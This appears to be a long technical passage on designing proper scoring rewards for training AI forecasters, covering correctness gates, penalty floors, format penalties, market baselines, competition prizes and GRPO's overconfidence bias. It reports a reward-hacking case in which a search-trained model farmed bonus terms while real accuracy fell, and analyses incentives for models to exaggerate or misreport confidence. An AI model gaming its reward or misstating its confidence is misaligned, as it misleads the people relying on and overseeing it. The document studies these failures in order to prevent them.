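When a model supplies its own answer, a designer might include the Brier term for confidence only if the answer is right, because a wrong answer seems to deserve no credit. Suppose the reward is 1 + 1 − (1 − p)² for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. Then p affects the reward only when the answer is right, and a higher p always increases it. The best report is therefore 100% for any answer with some chance of being right. This is another case of the forecaster's dilemma, with wrong answers given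 zero weight.

A softer gate distorts the best report less. If the confidence term counts at one tenth of its usual weight when the answer is wrong, the best report for an answer with a 40% chance of being right is 87%. The reverse gate, which penalizes confidence only when the answer is wrong, makes zero confidence the best report.

Developers nevertheless have good reason to like correctness gates. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching. The reward was a score for the answer's overlap with the reference, plus a bonus for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed commands. The model learned to collect the easier parts of this reward. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy on held-out questions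 had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Verma then multiplied every part of the reward except the answer score by a gate, a factor that is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for half overlap and 0.73 for a perfect match. A completely wrong answer could no longer earn anything for good searching habits, and the exploit stopped. In comparison runs, training without the gate continued but gave worse results, and training on the answer score alone collapsed around step 600.

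There is little evidence of how large the benefit is. Verma did not complete the tests that removed one component at a time. Two evaluations of the same model, on 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma also warns that if almost every answer is wrong, the gate stays shut and the model learns nothing from the other terms.

These results are consistent with the calculation for confidence, because Verma's gate applies to bonuses for searching habits and the model reports no probability. A gated bonus for good searching doesn't depend on the stated confidence, so for any given answer it doesn't change which confidence is best to report. A designer can therefore gate the behaviour bonuses and leave the confidence term ungated, so that it applies to both right and wrong answers.

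The gated terms can still affect which answer the model gives. When the reward is the Brier reward plus 1 for a right answer, right and wrong answers earn the same at zero confidence, so any net penalty on right answers makes them score below wrong ones there. If gated search penalties exceed gated bonuses by 0.1, only right answers lose that 0.1. An honest answer with probability q of being right then earns q² − 0.1q on average, which is negative when q is below 10%. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. Raising the correctness bonus by 0.1 removes the problem.

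### Floors on the penalty and limits on the report

The log reward for a confident mistake can be minus infinity, which would wreck a training run. Two common ways to prevent this look almost identical in code but affect honesty differently.

The first patch puts a floor under the probability given to the actual outcome. When Ye and colleagues use the log reward, they raise that probability to 0.001 if it is lower, and they point out that the resulting reward is no longer proper. Suppose a forecaster believes "no" has a probability of 0.0005. If "no" happens, reporting 0.0005 and reporting 0 both earn log 0.001. If "yes" happens, reporting 0.0005 for "no" earns slightly less than 0, while reporting 0 earns exactly 0. Reporting 0 therefore has the higher expected reward.

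Their counterexample covers beliefs below the floor, but the same comparison shows that the problem extends further, to almost three times the floor.

| Floor under the log reward | Beliefs for which 0% is the best report |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | Below 0.27% |
| 0.01 | Below 2.7% |
| 0.05 | Below 12.7% |

A floor of 0.001 does little harm, since a false claim of certainty gains at most about 0.001 in expected reward. With a floor of 0.05, a forecaster who believes an event has a 10% chance maximizes expected reward by reporting a probability of zero. Ye and colleagues avoid this problem in their main experiments by using the Brier reward, which needs no floor because its penalty is bounded.

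The second method is to clip the report, as Turtel and colleagues did in 2026 with limits of 0.001 and 0.999. A forecast of 100% then scores log 0.999 instead of 0 if it is right, and log 0.001 instead of negative infinity if it is wrong. The clipped score is still weakly proper, so forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. The only information readers lose is how far a belief lies beyond a limit.

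Tighter limits on forecasts hide more of what the forecaster believes. BLF, a forecasting system that Ye and colleagues compared with their model, restricts yes/no forecasts to between 5% and 95%, so a reader can't tell a belief of 96% from one of 99.9%.

Capping a bounded penalty can do more damage than flooring the log reward. Suppose a designer limits the Brier penalty to 0.25 so that no forecast scores worse than a 50% report. For any report above 50%, the penalty is then 0.25 if the outcome is "no", but it still shrinks as the report rises if the outcome is "yes". A forecaster who believes 70% has an expected reward of −0.138 for reporting 70% and −0.075 for reporting 100%. The best report for every belief above 50% is 100%, so the report reveals only which side of 50% the forecaster's belief is on.

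### Penalties for bad formatting

A program can score a forecast only if it can find the probability in the model's text. Ye and colleagues therefore subtract up to 1 point for a badly formed answer and up to 0.5 for calls to tools that don't exist. The program checks that the answer follows the required structure, that the probabilities are numbers and that they sum to between 0.95 and 1.05. It rescales them to sum to one before scoring, so a model gains nothing by reporting a total above or below one.

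Penalties for failing checks leave the best forecasts unchanged if at least one optimal forecaster passes every check. A penalty can never raise a model's total reward above its forecasting reward, so no model's total can exceed the optimal forecasting reward. An optimal forecaster that passes every check reaches this maximum because it incurs no penalty. Any other model that reaches it must also forecast optimally and pass every check.

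The proof assumes that honest forecasts can pass the checks. A check that rejects answers of exactly 50% because they look lazy violates this assumption, since it penalizes a forecaster who honestly believes 50%. Requiring whole percentages is a milder violation, since a belief of 0.4% must be reported as 0% or 1%. Ye and colleagues add that their result applies only to the optimum. During training, a model can raise its total reward by fixing its formatting while its forecasts get worse.

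### What should an unreadable forecast earn?

If the program can't find a probability, it has to assign some fixed reward. The model can always give an unreadable answer, so this reward must not exceed what an honest forecaster expects on the most uncertain question. That limit is the lowest point of the bowl G in the drawing that tests propriety.

| Reward | Lowest honest average | Published reward for an unreadable forecast |
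|---|---|---|
| Brier, yes/no event | −0.25 | −1 (Turtel and colleagues, 2026) |
| Log, yes/no event | −0.69 | −8 (Turtel and colleagues, 2026) |
| Spherical, yes/no event | 0.71 | 0 (Turtel and colleagues, 2026) |
| Brier, summed over four outcomes | −0.75 | −2 (Ye and colleagues) |

The spherical reward for a forecast p is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of p² + (1 − p)². All the published values are well below the limit. In Turtel and colleagues' 2026 experiments, at most 0.27% of any model's test forecasts were unreadable.

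A milder format penalty of −0.25 is also safe for a yes/no event under the Brier reward. It equals the lowest honest average in the table, so an unreadable forecast earns the same as a report of 50%. Under the log reward, −0.25 would be unsafe because anyone with a belief between about 7% and 93% would score better on average by submitting an unreadable forecast. It would also be unsafe under a Brier reward summed over four outcomes, where an honest forecaster who considers them equally likely expects −0.75.

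Even where a format penalty of −0.25 is safe for an honest forecaster, it can make an unreadable answer score better than a bad forecast. Under the Brier reward, this happens in expectation whenever the report is further from the model's belief than 50% is. For example, a model whose belief is 60% but which reports 95% has an expected reward of −0.36, so it would do better by giving an unreadable answer. Reporting 60% would be better still, but the model may take longer to learn to do that.

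Turtel and colleagues (2025) say they scored an unreadable forecast as −1 in training, and used a loss of 0.25 (a reward of −0.25) in evaluation to penalise missing answers less. They also call the milder value a "training reward" and say it avoids training collapse, so their account is not entirely consistent. Honest reporting is optimal under either value, but the training signals differ. Suppose a group of four answers contains reports of 50%, 60% and 70% and one unreadable answer, and the event does not happen. At −0.25, the unreadable answer scores 0.09 above the group average, so training reinforces it. At −1, it scores 0.48 below the average.

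### When a reward for good writing becomes a reward for bold forecasts

A model can avoid the same 2025 paper's penalties for gibberish, mixed languages and missing explanations whatever probability it reports, so the proof about format penalties applies to them. Gibberish became rarer with these guard-rails but did not disappear. The guarded model also trained on about ten times as many questions as the unguarded ones, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the guard-rails.

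A reward for the quality of an explanation, such as the one that Lee and colleagues propose for sound reasoning, is riskier because it can change the best report if it varies with the reported probability. If the model can earn as much for explaining a report of 55% as for explaining one of 90%, the best report stays the same. But suppose an AI judge finds decisive explanations more convincing, and its average reward rises steadily by 0.1 as the report moves from 50% to 100%. This has the same effect as the earlier distance bonus, even though the designer never mentioned boldness. Under the Brier reward, a model that believes 60% would then do best by reporting 70%.

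A length limit could have a similar effect if uncertain forecasts take more words to justify and so run over the limit more often.

A designer can look for such a hidden bonus by plotting the text reward against the reported probability for several answers to the same question. GRPO already samples answers this way, so the data are available during training. Comparing answers to different questions could mislead, because strong evidence may produce both clearer explanations and more extreme probabilities. That correlation is harmless, since the model can't change the evidence. If answers to the same question get a higher text reward when their probabilities are more extreme, half the slope is approximately how far the best report shifts under the Brier reward.

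## Does scoring against a market price or rival forecasters keep reports truthful?

An AI forecaster that can search the web will often find a prediction-market price, or the average forecast of a human crowd, for the question it has to answer. Copying that number earns a good Brier reward and takes no skill. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that claims of human-level AI forecasting can be circular for this reason. They suggest measuring how much a model improves on the crowd's forecast, which developers can then simply show to the model. Copying the forecast should then earn nothing. Whether reporting honestly still earns the highest expected reward depends on how the reward compares the model's forecast with the crowd's.

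### Subtracting the baseline's score

*Foresight Arena* computes an agent's Alpha Score by subtracting the agent's Brier penalty from the market's. If the market is at 60%, the agent reports 80% and the event happens, the market's penalty is 0.16 and the agent's is 0.04, so the agent earns 0.12. If the event does not happen, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.64, so the agent loses 0.28.

For a market price b, a belief q and a report p, the expected Alpha Score is

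(q − b)² − (q − p)².

The first term is what an honest forecaster gains by disagreeing with the market, and it is zero if the two agree. The second is the usual Brier penalty for misreporting. The score is strictly proper because the report can't change the market's penalty. It stays strictly proper even if the market knows more than the forecaster. The forecaster should then expect to lose, but still loses least by reporting its belief.

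The proof requires that the report not affect the market price. *Foresight Arena* records the price at the deadline for submitting forecasts. By then each agent has submitted only a cryptographic fingerprint of its forecasts, so traders can't react to them. The forecasts it reveals later must match the fingerprint.

Subtracting the market's score corrects for much of the difference in difficulty between questions. A Brier reward of −0.20 would be good on a set of close elections and terrible on a set of near-certainties, but a positive Alpha Score means on either set that the agent outscored the market. Subtraction can also reduce the role of luck. On a single question, the standard deviation of the Alpha Score is 2|b − p|√(q(1 − q)). A constant 50% forecast always receives a penalty of 0.25, so subtracting its score would leave the noise in the plain Brier reward unchanged. The Alpha Score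 is therefore less noisy than the plain reward whenever the report is closer to the market price than to 50%. If the agent says 10% and the market 5%, the Alpha Score's standard deviation is one eighth of the plain reward's.

Skill is still hard to detect, because good markets leave little to gain. *Foresight Arena* calculates that, if agents typically disagree with the market by 15 points, an evaluator needs about 350 forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.02, and about 1,400 for an edge of 0.01. Its published leaderboard comes from a simulation in which three agents with information beyond the price gained between 0.003 and 0.005, too little to distinguish from luck after 350 forecasts.

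### When the forecaster is part of the baseline

A baseline made from rival forecasts is riskier, because it may include the forecaster's own report. Suppose the baseline averages four forecasters' reports, and three of them report 30%. If the fourth believes 70% and reports it, the baseline rises to 40%, and the forecaster expects to beat it by 0.090. If it reports 62% instead, the baseline rises only to 38%, and the expected margin is 0.096. The forecaster does best by reporting closer to its rivals than it believes, because moving its report toward its belief also improves the baseline it has to beat.

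Averaging the four forecasters' scores instead of their forecasts removes this problem if the scores are weighted equally. As with GRPO's group average, this only reduces the weight on the forecaster's own score, here from 1 to 3/4. Unequal weights can bring the distortion back. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, consider language models that each submit a forecast and a wager, with larger wagers giving a forecast more weight in the combined prediction. Under an older payment rule, a model earns its wager times the gap between its score and the wager-weighted average of all scores, including its own. Its score therefore counts in proportion to its rivals' share of the total wagers.

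A model's share of the total wagered may depend on the outcome. Suppose a model wagers 1, and its better-informed rivals wager 3 in total when the event is going to happen and 1 when it isn't. The model's score then has a weight of 3/4 if the event happens and 1/2 if it doesn't, so a model that believes the event is 50% likely does best by reporting 60%.

Luo and colleagues remove the model from its own baseline. Its payment is

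wager × (own score − baseline from the others − c × wager),

where c is a positive constant. For any positive wager, the model does best by reporting its belief, whatever its rivals do and however much they know. The charge for large wagers also makes the best wager proportional to the model's expected advantage, and zero if it expects to do worse than the baseline. Under the older rule, the best wager was either nothing or the maximum allowed.

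The leave-one-out baseline can be the average of the rivals' scores or the score of their average forecast. Both keep reports truthful, but only the second removes the gain from copying the rivals' average forecast. Suppose two rivals report 20% and 80%. Their Brier rewards average −0.34 whether or not the event happens. A third forecaster who knows nothing else about the event can report 50%, score −0.25 and beat that baseline by 0.09. Under the second baseline the same report gains nothing, because the rivals' average forecast also scores −0.25.

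In their experiments, Luo and colleagues kept the language models fixed and trained only a small network to set each model's wager. The combined forecasts were about as good as those of methods with access to every model's internal state. But the experiments do not show whether the payment would train a model to report honestly, since no model's forecasts could change.

Leaving a forecaster's own report out of the baseline protects the honesty of that report, but the forecaster can still gain by making the baseline worse. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, note that someone could open puppet accounts and fill them with bad forecasts to look better by comparison. They also found that forecasters had reason to keep useful information to themselves. One of the ten best forecasters on Metaculus told them that this had led to commenting less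 over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes. A market price is harder to distort this way, though an agent that also trades could try.

### Rewarding only wins over the baseline

Because even a skilled model will often lose to a good market, a designer might replace negative Alpha Scores with zero. Suppose the market and the forecaster both put the probability at 30%. The honest report scores zero whether or not the event happens. A report of 100% scores 0.49 if the event happens and zero, instead of a negative number, if it doesn't, for an average of 0.147. A report of 0% scores 0.09 if the event doesn't happen and zero if it does, for an average of 0.063.

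The best report is always 0% or 100%, because a forecaster who can win but not lose should win by as much as possible. That report can even be on the opposite side of the market from the forecaster's belief. With the market at 30%, the best report is 100% for any belief above about 16%. A forecaster who believes 20%, and so thinks the market is too high, still does best by reporting 100%, because a win on the less likely outcome scores so much more.

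A fixed prize for beating the market distorts reports in a different way, because it can reward a forecaster for reporting on the wrong side of the market price. If the price is 30%, any higher report wins if the event happens, and any lower report wins if it doesn't. A forecaster that believes the probability is 40% thinks the market is too low, but it does best by reporting less than 30%, because it then expects to win 60% of the time.

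*Foresight Arena* proposes a future gate that would calculate the Alpha Score only on questions where the agent meaningfully disagrees with the market. This is statistically sound because, if an agent is right to disagree by d, its expected edge is d² while the noise grows only in proportion to d, so large disagreements provide more evidence of skill. As a reward, however, the gate would encourage exaggeration. Suppose only disagreements of at least 10 points count and the market is at 30%. A forecaster who believes 37% earns nothing by reporting 37% but expects 0.004 from reporting 40%. Every belief from 35% to 40% leads to the same report of 40%. As with the earlier gate around 50%, subtracting the score of the nearest report that counts, here 40%, would remove the incentive to exaggerate.

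### Dividing by the baseline's score

*Foresight Arena* describes the meteorologists' skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecaster's penalty to the baseline's, as the direct ancestor of its Alpha Score. On a single question, this ratio weights the two outcomes unequally. With a baseline of 30%, it divides the forecaster's penalty by 0.49 if the event happens and by 0.09 if it doesn't, so the same penalty counts more than five times as much when the event doesn't happen.

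The best report is then the tilted belief. A forecaster that agrees with the baseline at 30% should report about 7%. Its expected skill score is then 0.43, as if it had removed 43% of the baseline's error, even though the forecaster has no information that isn't already in the baseline.

The next table compares these rewards when the market is at 30% and the forecaster can see the price.

| Reward | Belief 20% | Belief 30% | Belief 37% |
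|---|---|---|---|
| Market's penalty minus the forecaster's | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| The same, with losses cut to zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fixed prize for beating the market | Anything below 30% | Anything below 30% | Anything below 30% |
| Only disagreements of 10 points or more | 20% | Anything between 20% and 40% | 40% |
| One minus the ratio of penalties | 4% | 7% | 10% |

Calculating the ratio from total penalties across many questions distorts reports less, because one outcome then barely changes the baseline's total. Suppose the baseline's penalties on the other questions average 0.2. For the forecaster who believes 30%, the best report is about 26% when the ratio covers ten questions and 29.6% when it covers a hundred. This fits Murphy's 1973 result, which applies only to independent forecasts. If all hundred questions depended on the same event, the best report would still be 7%.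 The result also doesn't apply when a training program calculates the ratio separately for each answer.

There is still a good reason to want a ratio. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events with a 5% chance. A model that predicts the rare events perfectly but does no better than the base rate on the coin flips has an average Brier penalty of 0.125. A model that improves only on the coin flips, lowering its penalty there from 0.25 to 0.15, averages about 0.10 and looks better. Subtracting the base rate's penalty would not change this ranking, because perfect forecasts would gain an average of only 0.0475 per rare-event question.

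Dividing the Alpha Score by b(1 − b), the baseline's expected penalty if b is the true probability, puts the two kinds of question on the same scale. The divisor depends on the price but not the outcome, so a forecaster that knows the price still does best by reporting its belief.

This safeguard fails if the price is hidden, because the divisor then carries information about the outcome. Suppose a forecaster believes 30% and knows that a well-calibrated market is equally likely to be at 10% or 50%. The reward counts more when the market is at 10%, which is also when the event is less likely, so the forecaster does best by reporting about 21%. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example for rival forecasters, in which an expert who believes 80% does best by reporting 84% because the competition scales scores by what other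 informed forecasters report. Subtracting a baseline, rather than dividing by it, is safe whether or not the forecaster can see it.

### Platform rules and easy questions

Platforms for human forecasters have had the same problems. Sempere and Lawsen examined the scoring rule that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, used in 2021. The site averaged a forecaster's daily Brier penalties over the days a question was open. If an event happened early, the question closed early, and the score covered only the first few days.

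Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves "no". The forecast for the first two weeks determines the whole score if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it if it doesn't, so the best report for those weeks is 74%. For an event with a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, the best report that day is 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, apparently from entering 1% as 1 instead of 0.01 in their formula.) The average would be proper if the site divided by the question's scheduled length rather than its actual length, because the first two weeks would then count equally whether or not the event happened.

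Sempere and Lawsen point to one question, on whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, where the crowd's early forecasts were high, as this rule encourages. They don't think forecasters did this deliberately, and a single question is weak evidence that the rule caused the high forecasts.

Even under a proper score, forecasters have an incentive to pick near-certain questions. Someone with an average Brier penalty of 0.16 can expect to raise it by answering any question whose true probability is between 20% and 80%, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecast between 40% and 60% will raise it whichever way the question resolves.

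Averaging the differences from a baseline doesn't fully solve this. If the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event is impossible, the forecaster gains only 0.0025 by saying so. Answering therefore lowers the average of a forecaster who usually gains 0.05 per question. Summing the differences instead removes the problem, because every honest forecast that improves on a visible baseline then adds to the total. A forecaster who agrees with the baseline neither gains nor loses by answering. If the baseline is hidden and better informed, though, the forecaster may still prefer to skip the question.

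The total has to compare each forecaster with the score of the crowd's average forecast. If a platform uses the average of individual scores instead, Sempere and Lawsen prove that copying the crowd's average forecast is never worse than leaving the question blank, and is better whenever the crowd's members disagree with each other. A forecaster can then make the same free gain as in the example of two rivals at 20% and 80% on every question where the crowd is split.

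### Prizes for first place

Many competitions rank forecasters by a proper score but give a prize only to the best. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters who believe an event has an 80% and a 90% chance of happening. If both report honestly, the forecaster who believes 80% wins only if the event doesn't happen, so it expects a 20% chance of winning. If it instead reports anything above 90%, it wins when the event happens, which raises that chance to 80%. In an earlier analysis, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modeled two forecasters rewarded with a mixture of a proper score and a bonus for being best. They found that forecasters who care about rank typically want to report more extreme probabilities than they believe.

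People do exploit such prizes. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 competition to predict college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. He built one model of the games and another of what competitors would submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule can give every forecaster a strict incentive for honesty if it picks the winner without any randomness. Such a rule can divide the possible outcomes into wins and losses in only finitely many ways, so some different reports must win in exactly the same cases. Their solution is a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score between 0 and 1, each forecaster's chance of winning is

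1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n.

These chances add up to 1. Each forecaster's chance rises in proportion to its own score, and it can't influence its rivals' scores, so reporting honestly gives it the best chance of winning. In the example, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if it reports 80% and a 49.4% chance if it reports 95%.

Dividing each score by the sum of all scores also gives chances of winning that add up to 1, but it fails for the same reason as the skill ratio. If a forecaster believes 50% and its rival always reports 100%, reporting 80% instead of 50% would raise the forecaster's chance of winning from 71% to 74%.

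The lottery makes honest reporting optimal but only weakly favors better forecasters. With 100 contestants, even a perfect forecaster can't have more than a 2% chance of winning. A second version holds a separate lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. Honest reporting remains optimal as long as forecasters can't learn anything about the other events from information about one event.

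Organisers often assume that an ordinary competition with many questions will produce honest forecasts, and a simulation by Sempere and Lawsen partly supports this. They simulated a perfect forecaster competing with 30 others over five questions. By misstating its uncertainty on two questions, the forecaster raised its chance of a top-three finish from 13.5% to 17.3%. After about ten questions, distorting a single answer helped much less.

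Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, prove that the assumption is false in general. In their counterexample, one forecaster knows whether each event has a 90% or a 10% chance, while everyone else knows only that the average is 50%. If the others report 50%, the informed forecaster can hedge by reporting 70% and 30%, which lowers its expected score but raises its chance of winning. With 32 events, it loses if 10 or more turn out the unlikely way when it reports honestly, but only if 13 or more do when it hedges. However many events there are, honest or nearly honest reporting by everyone is not an equilibrium, because at least one forecaster could gain by changing strategy.

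The report that gives a contestant the best chance of winning can be far from their belief even when it barely improves on honesty. In the 32-event example, an honest contestant wins about 99.92% of the time, and one who hedges wins more than 99.99%. A contestant who cares about anything besides winning might not bother to hedge. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be roughly honest if each has a realistic chance of winning and is sufficiently uncertain about the other's forecasts. They expect contestants to exaggerate again when several good forecasters compete, because each has to beat the best of the rest.

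### Gambling on AI benchmarks

A leaderboard can reward rank even if every model on it was trained with a strictly proper reward, because developers tend to keep and promote whichever model comes first. Paleka and colleagues point out that this favours gambling when many questions depend on the same uncertain event. Their example is a model forecasting the politics and economics of 2025 from September 2024, before the US presidential election. An honest model would average over both possible winners on every question, while a model that assumes one of them will win does either very well or very badly.

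In the extreme case, suppose the election settles every question and each candidate has an even chance of winning. An honest model reports 50% throughout and scores −0.25. Two other models each assume that a different candidate will win, so one scores 0 and the other −1. Each has an expected score of −0.5, twice the honest model's penalty, yet one of them always ranks first. Subtracting a market baseline wouldn't change the ranking, because it would shift all three scores by the same amount.

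Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current models gamble in this way, since their answers are often inconsistent with one another. But even without deliberate gambling, if developers test many models with different biases, the top scorer may just have been overconfident in the right direction. More questions from the same year wouldn't reveal this, because they would depend on the same election. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, changing both the date from which the model forecasts and the dates when questions resolve. A model that gambles would then have to guess right about a different major event each time.

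## Can training undo the incentive of a strictly proper reward?

The tests so far identify the report with the highest expected reward. A training program instead samples a few forecasts for a question, uses their rewards to make small updates to the model, and repeats this for thousands of questions. If the step from rewards to updates changes how much each outcome counts, training can push the model away from honest reports even though the reward is strictly proper. The standard version of GRPO includes a division that changes how much each outcome counts.

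### One subtraction and one division

Standard GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each forecast's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the forecast's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces that forecast. GRPO adds a tiny constant, ε, to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero.

The subtraction is harmless, as in the earlier example with groups of eight. Ye and colleagues prove that, in a group of G forecasts, it scales the expected update by 1 − 1/G without changing the update's direction.

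Dividing by the standard deviation is different because the standard deviation depends on the outcome. In the inflation question from the opening section, where the forecaster's belief is 0.7, the Brier rewards of the four forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.088 if prices rise by 4% and 0.210 if they don't. The division therefore magnifies the differences between rewards about 11 times in the first case but only about 5 times in the second.

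| Forecast | Subtraction only: yes | Subtraction only: no | Average | With division: yes | With division: no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.123 | +0.228 | −0.018 | −1.39 | +1.08 | −0.64 |
| 0.6 | −0.033 | +0.118 | +0.013 | −0.37 | +0.56 | −0.09 |
| 0.7 | +0.038 | −0.013 | **+0.023** | +0.42 | −0.06 | +0.28 |
| 0.9 | +0.118 | −0.333 | −0.018 | +1.33 | −1.58 | **+0.46** |

The honest forecast has the highest average advantage when only subtraction is used. Adding division gives the 0.9 forecast the highest average advantage instead, because division magnifies the reward for being confidently right more than the penalty for being confidently wrong.

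### Where the division moves the target

Weighting outcomes unequally makes the tilted belief the best report, as when a designer triples the reward for "yes". Ye and colleagues show that, for large groups, division has the same effect. Training moves the model toward

q(k)/(σₖ + ε), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one,

where q(k) is the belief in outcome k and σₖ is the standard deviation of the sampled forecasts' rewards if k occurs. For the four forecasts above, the target is about 85%.

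A designer's weights stay fixed during training, but these weights depend on what the model currently reports. Suppose the model has learned to be honest, and its reports cluster tightly around 70% with a spread of s. Near 70%, the Brier reward changes by 0.6 per unit of report if the event happens and by 1.4 if it doesn't. The two standard deviations are therefore about 0.6s and 1.4s, and the target is

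(0.7/0.6) / (0.7/0.6 + 0.3/1.4) ≈ 0.84.

If the reports move to 84%, the target moves to 93%, and as the reports follow, it moves to 97% and then 99%. The target's odds equal the belief's odds times the current reports' odds. For any belief above 50%, the target stays above the reports until they reach the top of the scale. For a belief of exactly 50%, the target equals the current reports, so training doesn't pull them toward 50% either.

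Changing to another smooth proper reward doesn't help. For reports clustered around m, the payoff's slope is (1 − m)w(m) if the event happens and −m·w(m) if it doesn't, where w(m) is the stake in Schervish's bets. Dividing each payoff by its standard deviation cancels the size of its slope, so the expected advantage rises with the report at a rate of (2q − 1)/s, where q is the belief and s is the spread of the reports. Apart from the factor 1/s, this is the slope of the expected value of the distance score, −|p − y|, which makes 100% the best report for every belief above 50%.

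The target can be less extreme than the belief. If the belief is 70% but the reports cluster around 40%, the target is 61%. Training then moves the reports toward the belief at first and overshoots it only later. With more than two outcomes, Ye and colleagues show that division can also flatten the forecast or move probability between outcomes. They prove that division sharpens the forecast whenever more likely outcomes have smaller standard deviations.

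They also give a reason why division can't preserve a reward's incentive. If ε is zero, multiplying every reward by a constant when the event happens leaves the divided advantages unchanged. GRPO with division therefore trains a model identically on the plain Brier reward and on a version that doubles the reward when the event happens. But a forecaster who believes the event has a 20% chance does best by reporting 20% under the plain reward and 33% under the doubled one.

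A large ε would weaken the distortion. With ε = 1 and a narrow cluster around 70%, the target would be only slightly above 70%. Ye and colleagues used an ε of one millionth when they tested division, which is far too small to matter here. Omitting the division avoids the distortion entirely.

### Overconfidence in practice

*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) compared standard GRPO with three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The first was a version of GRPO that only subtracts the group's average reward. The other two were RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other forecasts in the group, and PPO, which subtracts a second model's prediction of the reward. All four used the log reward.

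Their first test had known probabilities. They made up 10,000 questions in 20 categories, gave each category its own random rate of "yes" answers, and trained a minimal model that could report any whole percentage from 1% to 99%. After training with standard GRPO, the model reported 99% for categories with a true rate above 50% and 1% for those below it. In the second test, Qwen3-4B, a small language model, predicted whether altering one gene in a laboratory experiment would strongly affect a particular feature of a cell.

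| Method | Calibration error, made-up data | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with division | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy hardly differs because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast is on, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

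Bereket and Leskovec also found the feedback loop that the formula predicts. When a model's reports are spread evenly over the scale, the rewards vary equally under both outcomes, so division causes almost no bias. The bias appears as the reports gather around the true probability and grows as the reports become more extreme.

Ye and colleagues tested division on a much larger model and real events. They trained GLM-4.5-Air (106 billion parameters) with the Brier reward and with the log reward, each with and without division, and kept everything else the same within each pair. After 39 training steps, each model made 3,188 forecasts about events that closed between March and May 2026. The table gives the conventional Brier score, summed over outcomes. Lower scores are better.

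| Training reward | Brier score with division | Brier score without division | Unreadable with division | Unreadable without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.763 | 0.673 | 121 | 3 |
| Log | 0.779 | 0.687 | 10 | 13 |

Both models trained with division did worse overall than the untrained model they started from, which scored 0.731. Giving every option the same probability scored 0.771.

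Unreadable answers explain part of the gap under the Brier reward, because each received the worst possible score of 2. Leaving them out narrows the gap from 0.090 to about 0.04. Under the log reward, unreadable answers were rare in both runs, so almost all of the gap comes from the forecasts. Ye and colleagues found that division mainly harmed calibration, and that the models trained with it were too confident. Accuracy did not differ significantly in either pair.

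The significance tests account for the choice of test questions but not for randomness in training. The formula is only approximate because it assumes that all the forecasts in a group rest on the same evidence, while each attempt in these experiments ran its own searches and could find different articles. The result still agrees with the theory and the earlier experiments.

### Better evidence or better reporting?

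The main training run of Ye and colleagues, without division, improved the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. To measure how much of the improvement came from searching and how much from reporting, they saved the articles the model found before and after training, then gave each set to several models that had to forecast without searching.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
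|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by 0.011 to 0.016, depending on the model. Two models from other developers, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also benefited, so the trained model had not just learned to find articles that suited itself. Better reporting from the same articles improved the score by 0.058 to 0.060, about four times as much. The trained model was also ahead by 0.035 with no articles, so much of its advantage in reporting didn't depend on reading the news better.

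These figures measure changes in the information and reporting gaps, not their sizes. Nobody knows what probability the articles support, so the size of the remaining reporting gap is unknown.

Some of the improvement came from asking about each event on several dates. The 1,028 training events provided 3,965 dated forecasts, and each forecast was scored against the event's final outcome. Honest reporting stays optimal on each date because the expected reward for that forecast depends only on the information available then. A model trained with one date per event reached 0.668, compared with 0.626 for the model trained with several. Using several dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks before the event closed.

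### Training on ranked pairs

In a group of two forecasts, dividing by the standard deviation turns the advantages into +1 and −1, however close the rewards were, so the advantages reflect only which forecast did better and not by how much.

Some developers train models directly on such rankings. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and Schoenegger (2025) had two 14-billion-parameter models write two forecasts for each of 9,427 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They ranked each pair by closeness to the outcome, so a forecast of 4% ranked above one of 8% if the event didn't happen. They then trained the models on these rankings with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected text.

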